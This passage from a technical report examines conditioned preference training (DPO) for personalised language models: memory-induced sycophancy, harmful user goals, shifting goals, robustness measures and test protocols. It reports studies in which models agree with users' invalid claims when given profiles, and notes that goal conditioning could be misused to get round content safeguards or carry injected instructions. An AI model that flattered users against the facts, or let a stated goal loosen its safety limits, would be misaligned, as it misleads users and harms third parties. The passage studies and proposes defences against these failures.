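Condensed profiles seem to increase sycophancy more than the conversations they come from do. Jain and colleagues also gave models personal dilemmas in which an online community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Adding a memory profile made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45 points more likely to find no fault with the user, compared with 12 points for adding the conversations. For Claude Sonnet 4 the figures were 33 and 2. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise, which may explain part of the difference. Llama 4 Scout showed the opposite pattern. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) also reports more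 sycophancy with memory systems than with plain chat history, and traces much of it to the step that extracts the memories.

None of these studies trained a model with conditioned DPO, but their results suggest how such training could make a model more likely to agree with users' invalid claims. In Chatbot Arena, when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one 23.4 points more often than it was less agreeable. If $z$ records the user's belief, a conditioned reward can learn from such pairs which claims to agree with for each user. The preference for agreement depends on the source of the pairs, since the same comparison in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries, slightly favoured the less agreeable response (−2.3 points).

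Harmless-sounding goals can have the same effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rules for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.2 3B on rules that either emphasised or suppressed each of 20 values. For every value, emphasising it produced more inappropriate agreement than suppressing it, by an average of 2.95 points. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to encourage sycophancy. When they tested 20 random values, emphasis produced more inappropriate agreement than suppression for some and less for others.

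However, it is often legitimate for a model to agree with a user. Someone who values local jobs over cheap goods is not mistaken, and conditioning is meant to let the model argue from that priority. Personalisation also does not always cause sycophancy. The matching profile raised the failure rate by 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini but only 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus, and Jain and colleagues found no significant change for GPT 5.1 with profiles or conversations.

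The remedy is to let $z$ affect how a response weighs values but not the facts it states. A tariff usually raises the price of the goods it covers, whatever the user thinks of overseas products. How much that matters compared with local jobs is a question of values. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with memory, tests sycophancy about facts and about values separately. It also counts some deference on values as a failure, for instance when a user makes an exaggerated claim to invite agreement. The beliefs in GDPO can be about facts or values, so the developer has to mark which kind each one is when labelling the data.

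Pairs with the same winner under every goal serve this purpose in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the profile, or summarising it differently, when the model is in use and the task calls for correction. But knowing what users believe can help a model explain why they are wrong, so a well-trained model could keep $z$ and use it only to choose the explanation.

### Goals that would harm other people

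Wang and colleagues warn that people could misuse intent-driven generation to get around content safeguards. A model trained to serve whatever goal it receives does not learn which goals to refuse. With the beliefs that Yao and colleagues mine, this problem could enter through the preference data. If an annotator had preferred the script in the casino example, conditioned DPO would train the model to give harmful answers whenever $z$ is "disagree".

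One can write the reward as two parts,

$$r(x,z,y) = q(x,y) + v(x,z,y),$$

where $q$ covers accuracy and the safety of other people, and $v$ covers how well the response serves the goal. Keeping $z$ out of $q$ is not enough, because a large $v$ can outweigh it. Suppose that $v$ can differ by at most 2 between any two responses. If a harmful response loses 1.5 in $q$, some goal can still put it ahead by 0.5. If it loses 2.5, the harmless response leads by at least 0.5 under every goal. With $\beta = 0.1$ and an indifferent reference model, that means odds of at least 148 to 1. A reference model that receives the goal and favours the harmful response by ten to one would reduce the odds to about 15 to 1, which is a reason to leave harmful goals out of its input.

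DPO fits a single implicit reward that does not separate the two parts, so the preference pairs have to enforce the limit. The training set needs pairs in which the harmless response is preferred under every goal, including goals that ask for the harmful one. The goal-swap check can then include such goals, and the ranking should stay the same. A separate safety filter that does not take $z$ as input adds protection if this training fails.

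A stated goal should sometimes make the model more cautious about safety, but never less cautious. Instructions for opening a locked door are fine for someone who has locked themselves out. If the user says they want to get into a neighbour's house, the model should refuse. A user who intends harm can leave the goal out, so the default response has to be acceptable for anyone who might send the prompt.

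This rule is unfair to people with a good reason for an unusual request, such as a toxicologist who asks about lethal doses. If any user could unlock such answers by stating a profession, the limit would be useless, but a hospital that runs the system can confirm who its staff are. The developer could therefore relax the limit only for users whose role has been verified.

A broader objection is that somebody has to decide what counts as harm, and that decision could bring the majority's values back in through $q$. In the pair about clean needles for injecting drugs, a safety rule based on disapproval of drug use would favour the response that doesn't help. The best answer is to limit $q$ to false statements and serious harm to others, and to exclude opinions that most people dislike.

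### Changing goals and several goals at once

People change their minds during a conversation. The conditioned loss can handle this unchanged, since $z$ only has to be the same for the two responses in a pair, and each turn can have its own pairs. The difficulty is noticing the change. Old information should lose weight over time, and a new statement by the user should replace it.

In the 70/30 example, a user who has chosen B twice belongs to the minority with probability 0.97. Suppose that at each turn there is a 10% chance that the user's goal changes, with the new goal drawn from the population's shares. Without further evidence, the probability after $n$ turns is

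$$0.3 + 0.67 \times 0.9^n,$$

which falls below one half after 12 turns. At that point A becomes the better guess again, and a good moment to ask would have been somewhat earlier.

The influence of a user's profile or goal may fade too quickly or too slowly. In the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 32,000 tokens about technical subjects reduced the extra effect of a matching profile from 6.97 to 3.87 points. That helps if the profile is out of date or encourages sycophancy, but the influence of a goal that still matters may fade in the same way. Repeating the current goal just before each question would probably keep its influence steady, and would also give the developer a place to update it.

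A user may also have several goals at once. A-IPO's prompts allow for this by asking for a primary intent and optional secondary ones, but the classifier in the experiments was trained to assign a single label. Its probabilities sum to one, so a result of 0.5 for each of two intents could mean that the user has both or that the classifier is uncertain which one applies. The model should serve both goals in the first case and ask the user in the second. Separate yes-or-no probabilities for each intent would distinguish the two cases, since both would be near one if the user had both goals and near 0.5 if the classifier were uncertain.

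When a user has several goals, combining them is better than picking one at random. Suppose someone wants to be free of debt by retirement and also to build wealth. Paying off the mortgage has a reward of 2 under the first goal and 0 under the second, investing in shares has 0 and 2, and splitting the money has 1.5 under both. A model that acts on only one goal will recommend putting all the money into either the mortgage or shares. Averaging the rewards across both goals gives 1 for each of those options and 1.5 for the split, so the model will recommend the split, as this user would want.

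The average depends on the scale of each reward, and choices alone do not determine that scale, so the developer would still have to set the weights. A simpler solution is to write both goals and the user's priorities into the prompt and let the model weigh them. The model may still neglect one goal in favour of another, as Jang and colleagues' image model did when trained without a safeguard, so training it on combinations of goals is safer than relying on it to balance them.

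## Testing whether conditioning makes a model more robust

A model is robust if it keeps working when conditions differ from those in training. For a conditioned model, at least five kinds of robustness matter, and a good result on one is only weak evidence of good results on the others. In the table, agreement is again how often the model gives the response the user would have chosen.

| Kind of robustness | Measure |
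|---|---|
| Serving every group | Agreement for the worst-served group |
| A changed mix of users | Change in average agreement when the groups' shares change |
| Goals unseen in training | Accuracy on goals held out of training, compared with accuracy on familiar ones |
| Wrong goal labels | Agreement at each error rate, and the rate at which pooled DPO does better |
| Adversarial prompts | Share of attacks that succeed, with and without a goal in the input |

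Conditioning can improve one of these measures and worsen another. In the 70/30 example, it raises the minority's agreement from 0.1 to 0.9 if the labels are correct, but wrong labels can cancel the gain. An attacker can also write instructions in the goal, so a fair test includes the same attacks in the question and in the goal.

### A changed mix of users

A developer who knows the agreement for each group can calculate the effect of a new mix without collecting more data. Let $s$ be the share of users in the group that prefers A. Pooled DPO trained at $s = 0.7$ gives practically everyone A, so its average agreement is

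$$0.9s + 0.1(1-s) = 0.1 + 0.8s.$$

The unconditioned model's average agreement is 0.66 when 70% of users belong to the group it agrees with more, and falls to 0.34 when only 30% do. A conditioned model that knows each user's type has an agreement of 0.9 in both groups, so its average stays at 0.9 whatever the mix.

This calculation assumes that both groups appeared in training often enough for the model to learn what each wants. It also assumes that every user's label is correct, and that each group keeps the same preferences and asks the same kinds of question when the groups' shares change. The constant 0.9 follows arithmetically from these assumptions and is not evidence about any trained model.

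The advantage shrinks when some labels are missing. In the earlier case where 29% of users in each group have no label and get A by default, the reversal lowers average agreement from 0.83 to 0.74. GDPO also depends on the mix, because it draws beliefs from the group's old shares. Its agreement falls from 0.56 to 0.44 and stays there until the developer updates the shares.

Pooled DPO can also recover, but only through retraining. With enough new pairs, it would learn to give everyone B, which would bring its average back to 0.66 but serve the other group badly.

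### Goals that go with particular prompts

People with different goals often ask about different things. Suppose the majority asks only about imported food and the minority only about imported cars. A model can then reach an agreement of 0.9 by answering every food question in favour of imports and every car question against them, without using the user's goal. It does equally well on held-out conversations from the same users. But when someone from the majority asks about a car, the model gives the minority's answer, and agreement drops to 0.1.

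Using the goal lowers the model's loss only if the groups' questions overlap. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and let $\rho$ be the share of each group's questions that concern its usual topic. If $\rho = 0.5$, the topic gives no information about which group a user belongs to, and using the goal lowers the loss by 0.368 nats per pair. At 0.9 the reduction is 0.146 nats, and at 1 it is zero.

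The user's goal influences both the prompt and the choice of response, which *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes as confounding. Telling the model the goal removes the confounding only if there is overlap, which means that users with each goal have some chance of seeing every relevant kind of prompt and response. Without overlap, the data don't show what users with some goals would choose on some prompts.

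They tested this on HH-RLHF, where the prompts written to judge helpfulness differ from those written to judge harmlessness. They used a version of the dataset with synthetic labels that gave the winner under each objective for both kinds of prompt, so they could vary how often the objective matched the prompt type, from half the time to always. They trained explicit reward models that received the correct objective with every pair, and tested them on matched and mismatched combinations of objective and prompt type.

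When objective and prompt type always matched in training, the models did well on new matched pairs, but their accuracy on mismatched pairs fell to just below 55%. Training on more mismatched pairs improved this accuracy for every design. The simplest design added the objective to the model's input. A second design, which used one network to represent the text and a separate output for each objective, did significantly better. An adversarial version did better still. It added a classifier trained to predict the objective from the network's representation of the text, and trained the network to make that prediction fail.

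Neither improved design is a general solution for conditioned DPO. A separate output for each goal works for a short list of goals, but not for goals that users write in their own words. The adversarial version may remove too much information, since the type of prompt can affect which response is better. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note, for example, that a summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing.

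Changing the data is more reliable. A developer can ask users to judge responses to prompts from people with other goals. PRISM's participants, by contrast, scored only responses to their own prompts.

A model can also fail to separate qualities of the responses that usually occur together. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback's scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. They weighted truthfulness one quarter and following instructions three quarters to determine the winner of each pair, but the model's input was only the text. The table shows the model's accuracy on new pairs where the two scores had the same correlation as in training, and on pairs where the correlation was negative.

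| Correlation in training | Same correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63. A model trained on such data could have trouble with a user who wants accuracy even at the expense of following instructions, but an ordinary test set would hardly reveal this.

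### Whether models follow a stated value

A goal in the input cannot make a model more robust if the model does not act on it. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six models that rank responses, four general language models and two trained reward models, act on what they are told about a user. Each user profile combined about 200 statements based on one person's answers to the World Values Survey with four style preferences, such as a warm or a cold tone. The model had to pick the response that suited the profile. Crossing 288 profiles with 24 questions and various combinations of value and style gave 165,888 comparisons.

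The best model's accuracy rose from 42% without a profile to about 75% with the full profile, and to above 99% with only the relevant statements. The gap between the last two figures overstates the effect of irrelevant statements, because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly when given the relevant statements alone. Still, the gap suggests that a developer should select the part of a profile that is relevant to the question before using it as $z$.

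When one response had the user's preferred style and the other matched the user's values, with no instruction about which mattered more, all six models favoured style, by about 33 percentage points on average. Values took up far more of the profile than style did, but the bias remained when Ghate and colleagues used four statements of each kind.

In *Robot Values*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested ten image-and-text models that roboticists use to plan actions. The benchmark has 8,707 synthetic household scenes with several possible actions each. In one scene, a robot can mop up spilled water or comfort a crying woman. The researchers first recorded each model's default action, then told the model to prioritise a particular value.

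| | Value matches the default | Value conflicts with the default |
|---|---|---|
| Model that always repeats its default | 100% | 0% |
| Random choice | about 35% | about 20% |
| Average of the ten models | 73.9% | 19.3% |
| Range of the ten models | 65.3–79.7% | 13.4–24.6% |

The instruction often made the models abandon their default, but they then picked the right action no more often than a random choice would. If they had simply ignored the instruction, they would have scored close to zero in the last column. Failure to understand the actions explains only part of their low accuracy, because even when a model correctly identified which value an action served, its accuracy in conflicting cases was between 15.9% and 29.3%.

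Fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter model to choose the action for a given value improved its results in conflicting cases from 18.0% to 77.8%, on scenes held out of training. The poor results were therefore not a fixed limit, even for a small model.

Neither benchmark tests conditioned DPO. EValueSteer's results support shortening profiles and checking that style does not override values, but the six models it tested had not been trained on such profiles. Robot Values shows that writing a value into the prompt may not be enough for models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and that training with the value as an input can help. It doesn't establish that DPO would work as well as the fine-tuning Han and colleagues used, or that much larger current models have the same weakness. Both benchmarks ask models to choose between fixed options, so neither tests what a model writes.

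### The implicit reward and unseen goals

DPO's implicit reward can represent any Bradley-Terry reward, but training may not find one that works on unfamiliar data. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared the implicit reward with an explicit reward model trained on the same preference pairs. It measured how often each reward ranked the chosen response above the rejected one, using three random seeds and three models with 2 or 7 billion parameters.

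On new data from the training distribution, the explicit and implicit reward models did about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments. Across five kinds of distribution shift, the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

Lin and colleagues ran two further tests to separate changes in the prompts from changes in the responses. In the first, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In the second, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but took the responses from another model. The explicit reward did better in both tests.

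The difference also affected later training. Lin and colleagues repeatedly generated new responses, ranked them with one of the two rewards and ran DPO on the rankings. After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval was 13.9% with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit one. Ordinary DPO had reached 10.1%.

A goal that never occurred in training changes the model's input much as an unfamiliar prompt does, so conditioned DPO may rank responses under new goals less accurately than a conditioned reward model would. This is an inference, because Lin and colleagues did not use goals, and the effect could differ in size from the one they found. The Mistral model that improved on Multifaceted Bench after training on preference reversals was an explicit reward model, so a DPO model might have gained less.

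Han and colleagues offer some evidence on unfamiliar values. They fine-tuned a model on household norms such as privacy and safety, and its accuracy rose from 48.0% to 53.5% on ValuePortrait, a text benchmark with a different list of values. The gain in household scenes with conflicting norms was about eleven times as large, so success on familiar kinds of goal is a poor predictor of success on new ones.

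One remedy is to train an explicit reward model that takes the goal as input, use it to label new pairs under many more goals, and then train the policy on those pairs with DPO. This adds back the reward-modelling stage that DPO was meant to avoid, and the reward model will also make mistakes on new goals.

### Methods that do not need a goal in use

A model with no information about the user must treat both groups alike. If it gives A with probability $p$, its agreement is $0.66p + 0.34(1-p)$ for the 70/30 population and $0.34p + 0.66(1-p)$ after the shares reverse. The two always add up to 1, so such a model can do better on one mix only by doing worse on the other.

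The table applies this to several methods trained on the original population, with $\beta = 0.1$ and an indifferent reference model. The figures are calculated optima, not experimental results.

| Method | Needed in training | Agreement at 70/30 | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled DPO | Pairs | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Worst-group DPO, group left out of the prompt | Group labels | 0.50 | 0.50 |
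| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.1$ | Choice rates | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| MixDPO | Pairs | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Calibrated ensemble, one reward drawn at random | Choice rates | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Conditioned DPO, type known in use | Types | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Worst-group DPO comes from Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. It minimises the largest of the groups' losses,

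$$\min_\pi \max_g \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi, \mathcal{D}_g),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_g$ contains group $g$'s pairs. During training, groups with high losses gain weight, so their pairs have more influence on the model. In the 70/30 example with one shared policy, the two losses are equal at a margin of zero, so the model gives A and B equally often.

Ramesh and colleagues also add the group to the prompt, so their version needs a goal variable when the model is used. The model can then minimise each group's loss separately. With enough data and a flexible enough model, it would reach the same optimum as conditioned DPO, and the weights would make no difference. The weights matter when a group has little data or is harder to learn. Ramesh and colleagues report better results for the worst-served groups on survey data from different countries, but acknowledge that focusing on the worst case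 may lower average performance.

A group's loss can be high even when the model serves it well. In the earlier example, the careful and hurried groups choose their favoured responses 99% and 75% of the time, so their lowest possible losses are 0.056 and 0.562 nats. The hurried group would keep gaining weight even after the model had learned its preferences perfectly. Comparing each group's loss with the lowest it can reach would avoid this, an approach similar to Chidambaram and colleagues' regret.

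DPO-PRO, from Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, is a form of distributionally robust DPO, which trains for the least favourable data within some distance of the data observed. Earlier versions let the prompts and responses vary too, which Kim and colleagues consider too cautious. DPO-PRO varies only the choice rate. If a share $q$ of labels favours the first response, the loss uses the least favourable rate within

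$$q \pm \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)},$$

where $\rho$ is now a setting for the degree of caution. In the 70/30 example, $q$ is 0.66. With $\rho = 0.1$, the least favourable rate for a model that prefers A is 0.51, and the trained model gives A only 60% of the time. Where everyone prefers A at a rate of 0.9, the rate falls only to 0.81, and the model still gives A almost always.

DPO-PRO thus keeps the model's preference weak wherever labels conflict, even when the conflict comes from opposite goals rather than mistakes. In that case, neither group reliably gets what it wants. The method also needs several labels per pair or an estimated choice rate. With a single label, $q$ is 0 or 1, the interval has zero width, and the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO.

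MixDPO needs only ordinary pairs. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, replace the fixed $\beta$ with a distribution and average the choice probability over it:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\,\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta\big)\Big],$$

where $\Delta_\theta$ is the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. This allows people to differ in how strongly they prefer a response. Because $\beta$ is always positive, it cannot make one group prefer A and another prefer B, and Imai and colleagues state this limit themselves. In the example, MixDPO therefore still gives nearly everyone A.

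MixDPO can nevertheless improve a shared model. With Pythia-2.8B on PRISM, the win rate against a supervised fine-tuned model was 51.1% for DPO and 59.6% or 62.3% for MixDPO, depending on the distribution. The margins also improved when Imai and colleagues gave every demographic subgroup equal weight. But on HH-RLHF, the distribution that did best on PRISM lowered the win rate from DPO's 69.3% to 58.2% with Pythia, and from 71.6% to 54.9% with Llama-3.2-1B. The other distribution did slightly better than DPO with both models, so it is the safer choice.

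Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward with a small weighted set, or ensemble. If 66% of annotators prefer one response, the rewards that rank it higher should have 66% of the weight. They prove that on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ rewards are enough to achieve an average squared error of $\varepsilon$. The method uses the share of annotators who prefer each response but does not require their identities.

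Each reward yields a policy, and a developer can pick a policy at random, show users several answers or let them choose. The rewards don't necessarily correspond to real groups, because many different sets of rewards fit the same choice rates. Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove rewards that disagree unusually often with the population while losing only a limited amount of accuracy. This guards against extreme views but could also remove the views of a small minority.

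*VC-Soup* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) merges models trained on single values, after discarding preference pairs on which the values conflict. It uses reward models to score both responses in each pair on every value, then measures how close the score gaps are to being equal and positive. With two values, gaps of 2 and 1 give a consistency of 0.95, while gaps of 2 and −1 give 0.32, so a threshold of 0.7 would keep only the first pair. The method then trains a DPO model for each value on the remaining pairs and averages the models' parameter changes, with weights that set the balance between values.

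The table shows scores from two reward models for versions of LLaMA2-7B.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.269 | −0.518 |
| DPO for helpfulness | 2.371 | −2.555 |
| DPO for harmlessness | −1.619 | 1.115 |
| Both models merged, no filtering | 1.624 | −0.01 |
| DPO for helpfulness, filtered pairs | 2.095 | 0.116 |
| DPO for harmlessness, filtered pairs | 1.248 | 0.71 |
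| VC-Soup: filtered and merged | 2.199 | 0.568 |

Filtering accounts for much of the gain, but it also limits how far the model can adapt. Xu and colleagues found that a higher threshold improved the trade-offs but narrowed their range. In the mortgage example, overpaying the loan might have a gap of 2 under one goal and −2 under the other. Its consistency would then be zero, so filtering would remove it. Somebody must also choose the weights, which act as a goal variable if they differ between users.

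The choice between these methods depends on why people disagree and what the developer knows about them. DPO-PRO suits data with many labelling errors, and MixDPO suits users who broadly agree but differ in how strongly they feel. VC-Soup suits a few named values when most prompts have an answer that serves all of them. If groups want opposite things and the model has no information about who is asking, worst-group DPO can keep it from always following the majority, while an ensemble can show users the range of views. Conditioned DPO is better when users want opposite things and the developer can reliably learn their goals.

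### A test protocol

Testing conditioned DPO requires several baselines, because any gain it shows over pooled DPO combines the benefit of having the goal with the benefit of the training.

| Comparison for the conditioned model | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Pooled DPO without the goal | Combined effect of the goal and the training |
| Pooled DPO with the goal in the prompt | Effect of training on conditioned pairs |
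| A current model simply told the goal | Whether the special training is needed at all |
| The same conditioned model with another user's goal | Effect of having the right goal |
| An explicit reward model that receives the goal | Accuracy lost by using the implicit reward |

For a developer, the most important baseline is the current model, given the user's goal. In Singh and colleagues' tests, a 3-billion-parameter model given the true persona without further training did as well as the best version of FSPO. The small models in Robot Values did need training, so this baseline may or may not match a trained model. It should be tested both with the full profile and with only the statements that matter, so that irrelevant text does not put it at an unfair disadvantage. Every method should also be tuned equally. Imai and colleagues, by contrast, tried three learning rates for MixDPO's distribution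 but kept DPO's $\beta$ at 0.1.

The test set should cover users and kinds of goal that are absent from the training data, because a model could handle new wordings of familiar goals without being able to apply a new goal. Users should also judge some pairs of responses to other people's prompts. The developer can then report accuracy separately for common and rare combinations of goal and prompt, which would show whether the model guesses the goal from the prompt's topic.

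A paper should report the result for each group, the lowest group result, and two averages, one weighting comparisons equally and the other weighting groups equally. In the 70/30 example, pooled DPO scores 0.66 on the first average and 0.50 on the second. Readers can also use the group results to calculate performance for other mixes of users.

Small groups need more test data than they would get in a random sample. With 425 examples, the number Imai and colleagues used for each dataset, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. For a group that makes up a tenth of the examples, the standard error is 7.6 points, and reducing it to 2.5 points takes 400 examples from that group.

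To test the effect of wrong goal labels, the developer can replace the goals of 10%, 20% and 30% of users, first only when the model is used and then in training as well. Random replacements are easy to interpret, but errors from the system that will infer the goals are more realistic, since they may fall mostly on one group. A separate test should reverse some of the preference labels while leaving the goals correct, because the two kinds of error have different remedies and a combined test would be hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues reverse preferences by mixing each choice rate with its opposite, so if 20% of labels flip, a true rate of 0.9 becomes 0.74.

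People who hold the goals should judge the written answers without knowing which model produced them. Language-model judges can extend the test once the developer has checked them against these people. The bias in EValueSteer shows why they should not replace the human judges, since a language-model judge could reward a model for matching a user's tone while missing the user's values. Automatic measures can also contradict each other. For example, Xu and colleagues found that one method compared with VC-Soup scored well with reward models but poorly with GPT-4.

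The developer should train the model with at least three random seeds, preferably five or more, and report the spread for each group, since an average can be stable while a small group's results vary widely. It also helps to set the criterion for success in advance. A demanding criterion would require the conditioned model to beat a current model told the same goal, for the worst-served group and on goals held out of training.
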